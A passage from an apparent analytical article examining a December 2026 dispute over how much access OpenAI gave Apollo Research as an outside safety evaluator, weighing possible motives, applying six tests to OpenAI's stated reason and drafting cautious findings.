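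Protecting trade secrets is a somewhat better explanation, because the details of training are among the most valuable things Apollo could learn. But OpenAI had agreed to let METR see checkpoints and transcripts from its largest reinforcement learning run, which presumably contain secrets at least as valuable.

That offer to METR is also weak evidence against fear of bad findings as the motive, since a company with something to hide would be unlikely to invite a critical tester into its largest run. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access publicly is weak evidence too, because OpenAI must have known that Apollo could complain about narrow access, and it has a political reason to avoid such complaints. Faisal writes that OpenAI argues against government-led oversight by pointing to the outside groups it hosts. But OpenAI may not have expected Apollo to complain so soon.

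A shortage of staff time would explain why OpenAI started small and plans to add more later. The launch schedule is a less plausible explanation, because OpenAI has not tied the four months to any release.

OpenAI may also never have decided to narrow Apollo's access. Reinforcement learning is one part of a model's training, so Meinke's phrase would describe METR's published scope fairly well. OpenAI may have planned all along to give Apollo a similar assignment and thought this fit the word "selected", while Apollo read the announcement as a promise of several models. Such vague wording could lead to this dispute even if both sides were honest.

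Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote on X that Altman's offer was "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators, so he knows what such work requires. But OpenAI had dismissed him weeks before it announced the agreements, and he was probably inferring the motive from the published terms. His theory could explain the gap between September and November, but not why Apollo would get less in December than OpenAI had announced three weeks earlier.

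### The six tests

OpenAI gave no security reason for limiting Apollo's access to the scope that Meinke described. Its stated reason was that this is a first phase without established standards, and that access will deepen. The table applies the tests to that reason.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Passed | OpenAI had called the agreements a first phase in November, before Apollo complained about the scope |
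| Stability | Passed | Chen still described the access as "initial" in December |
| Consistency | Unknown | METR's first assessment also covers one training run, but nobody has published Apollo's exact limits next to METR's |
| Cost | Unknown | Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's own new safety staff also start with one run and a list of approved contacts |
| Fit | Unknown | A first phase explains a small start, but not a final scope too small for the four claims |
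| Alternatives | Unknown | Talks continue, and neither side has said what Apollo proposed or what OpenAI offered in return |

The two passes are weak evidence because a company can call almost any limit a first phase and keep saying so for years. The explanation will become easier to test over the four months, since if OpenAI is going to deepen access, it has to do so before Apollo's team leaves.

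The four unknowns are unsurprising, because the dispute was only days old and most of the relevant documents belonged to the two parties.

### The finding on 6 December 2026

The evidence supports a firm statement about the pledge and a cautious one about the dispute.

On the pledge, a fair finding would be:

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators narrower access than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Transluce said its own terms were narrower than he had promised, and Apollo could speak freely only to employees OpenAI had approved. OpenAI said that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

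On the dispute with Apollo:

Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of one model's training, which would be less than OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI disputed this description, and talks were continuing. OpenAI gave no specific reason for the scope Apollo described and did not cite security. A shortage of staff time, a wish to protect trade secrets or a disagreement over vague terms could explain that scope.

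The second finding leaves out the word "refused" because Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI had not made a final decision. It also leaves out "pretext" because there is no evidence of one.

Several documents could change it:

- **The signed agreement.** If it names several models for the first stage, OpenAI was giving Apollo less than it had agreed to. If it names one training run, Apollo was unhappy with terms it had accepted.
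- **The message in which OpenAI told Apollo how it read the scope.** Its date and author matter most. A note from an engineering manager about staff time would point to a different motive than one from the legal department about trade secrets.
- **Apollo's requests and OpenAI's replies.** These would show whether Apollo proposed a safer or cheaper way to examine more models, and whether OpenAI's explanation changed.
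- **METR's agreement with OpenAI.** If METR's terms are just as narrow, OpenAI probably applied one policy to both. If they are much wider, Apollo could reasonably ask what set it apart.
- **Records of any appeal.** OpenAI's protocols cover dispute resolution, and an appeal would probably make somebody at the company defend the scope in writing.

Most of these may stay private, but Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests OpenAI approved and declined. Its six weeks should end in mid-January 2027. If OpenAI grants most of Transluce's requests while still limiting Apollo to one part of one model, it will be harder to believe that OpenAI has a general policy of starting small.
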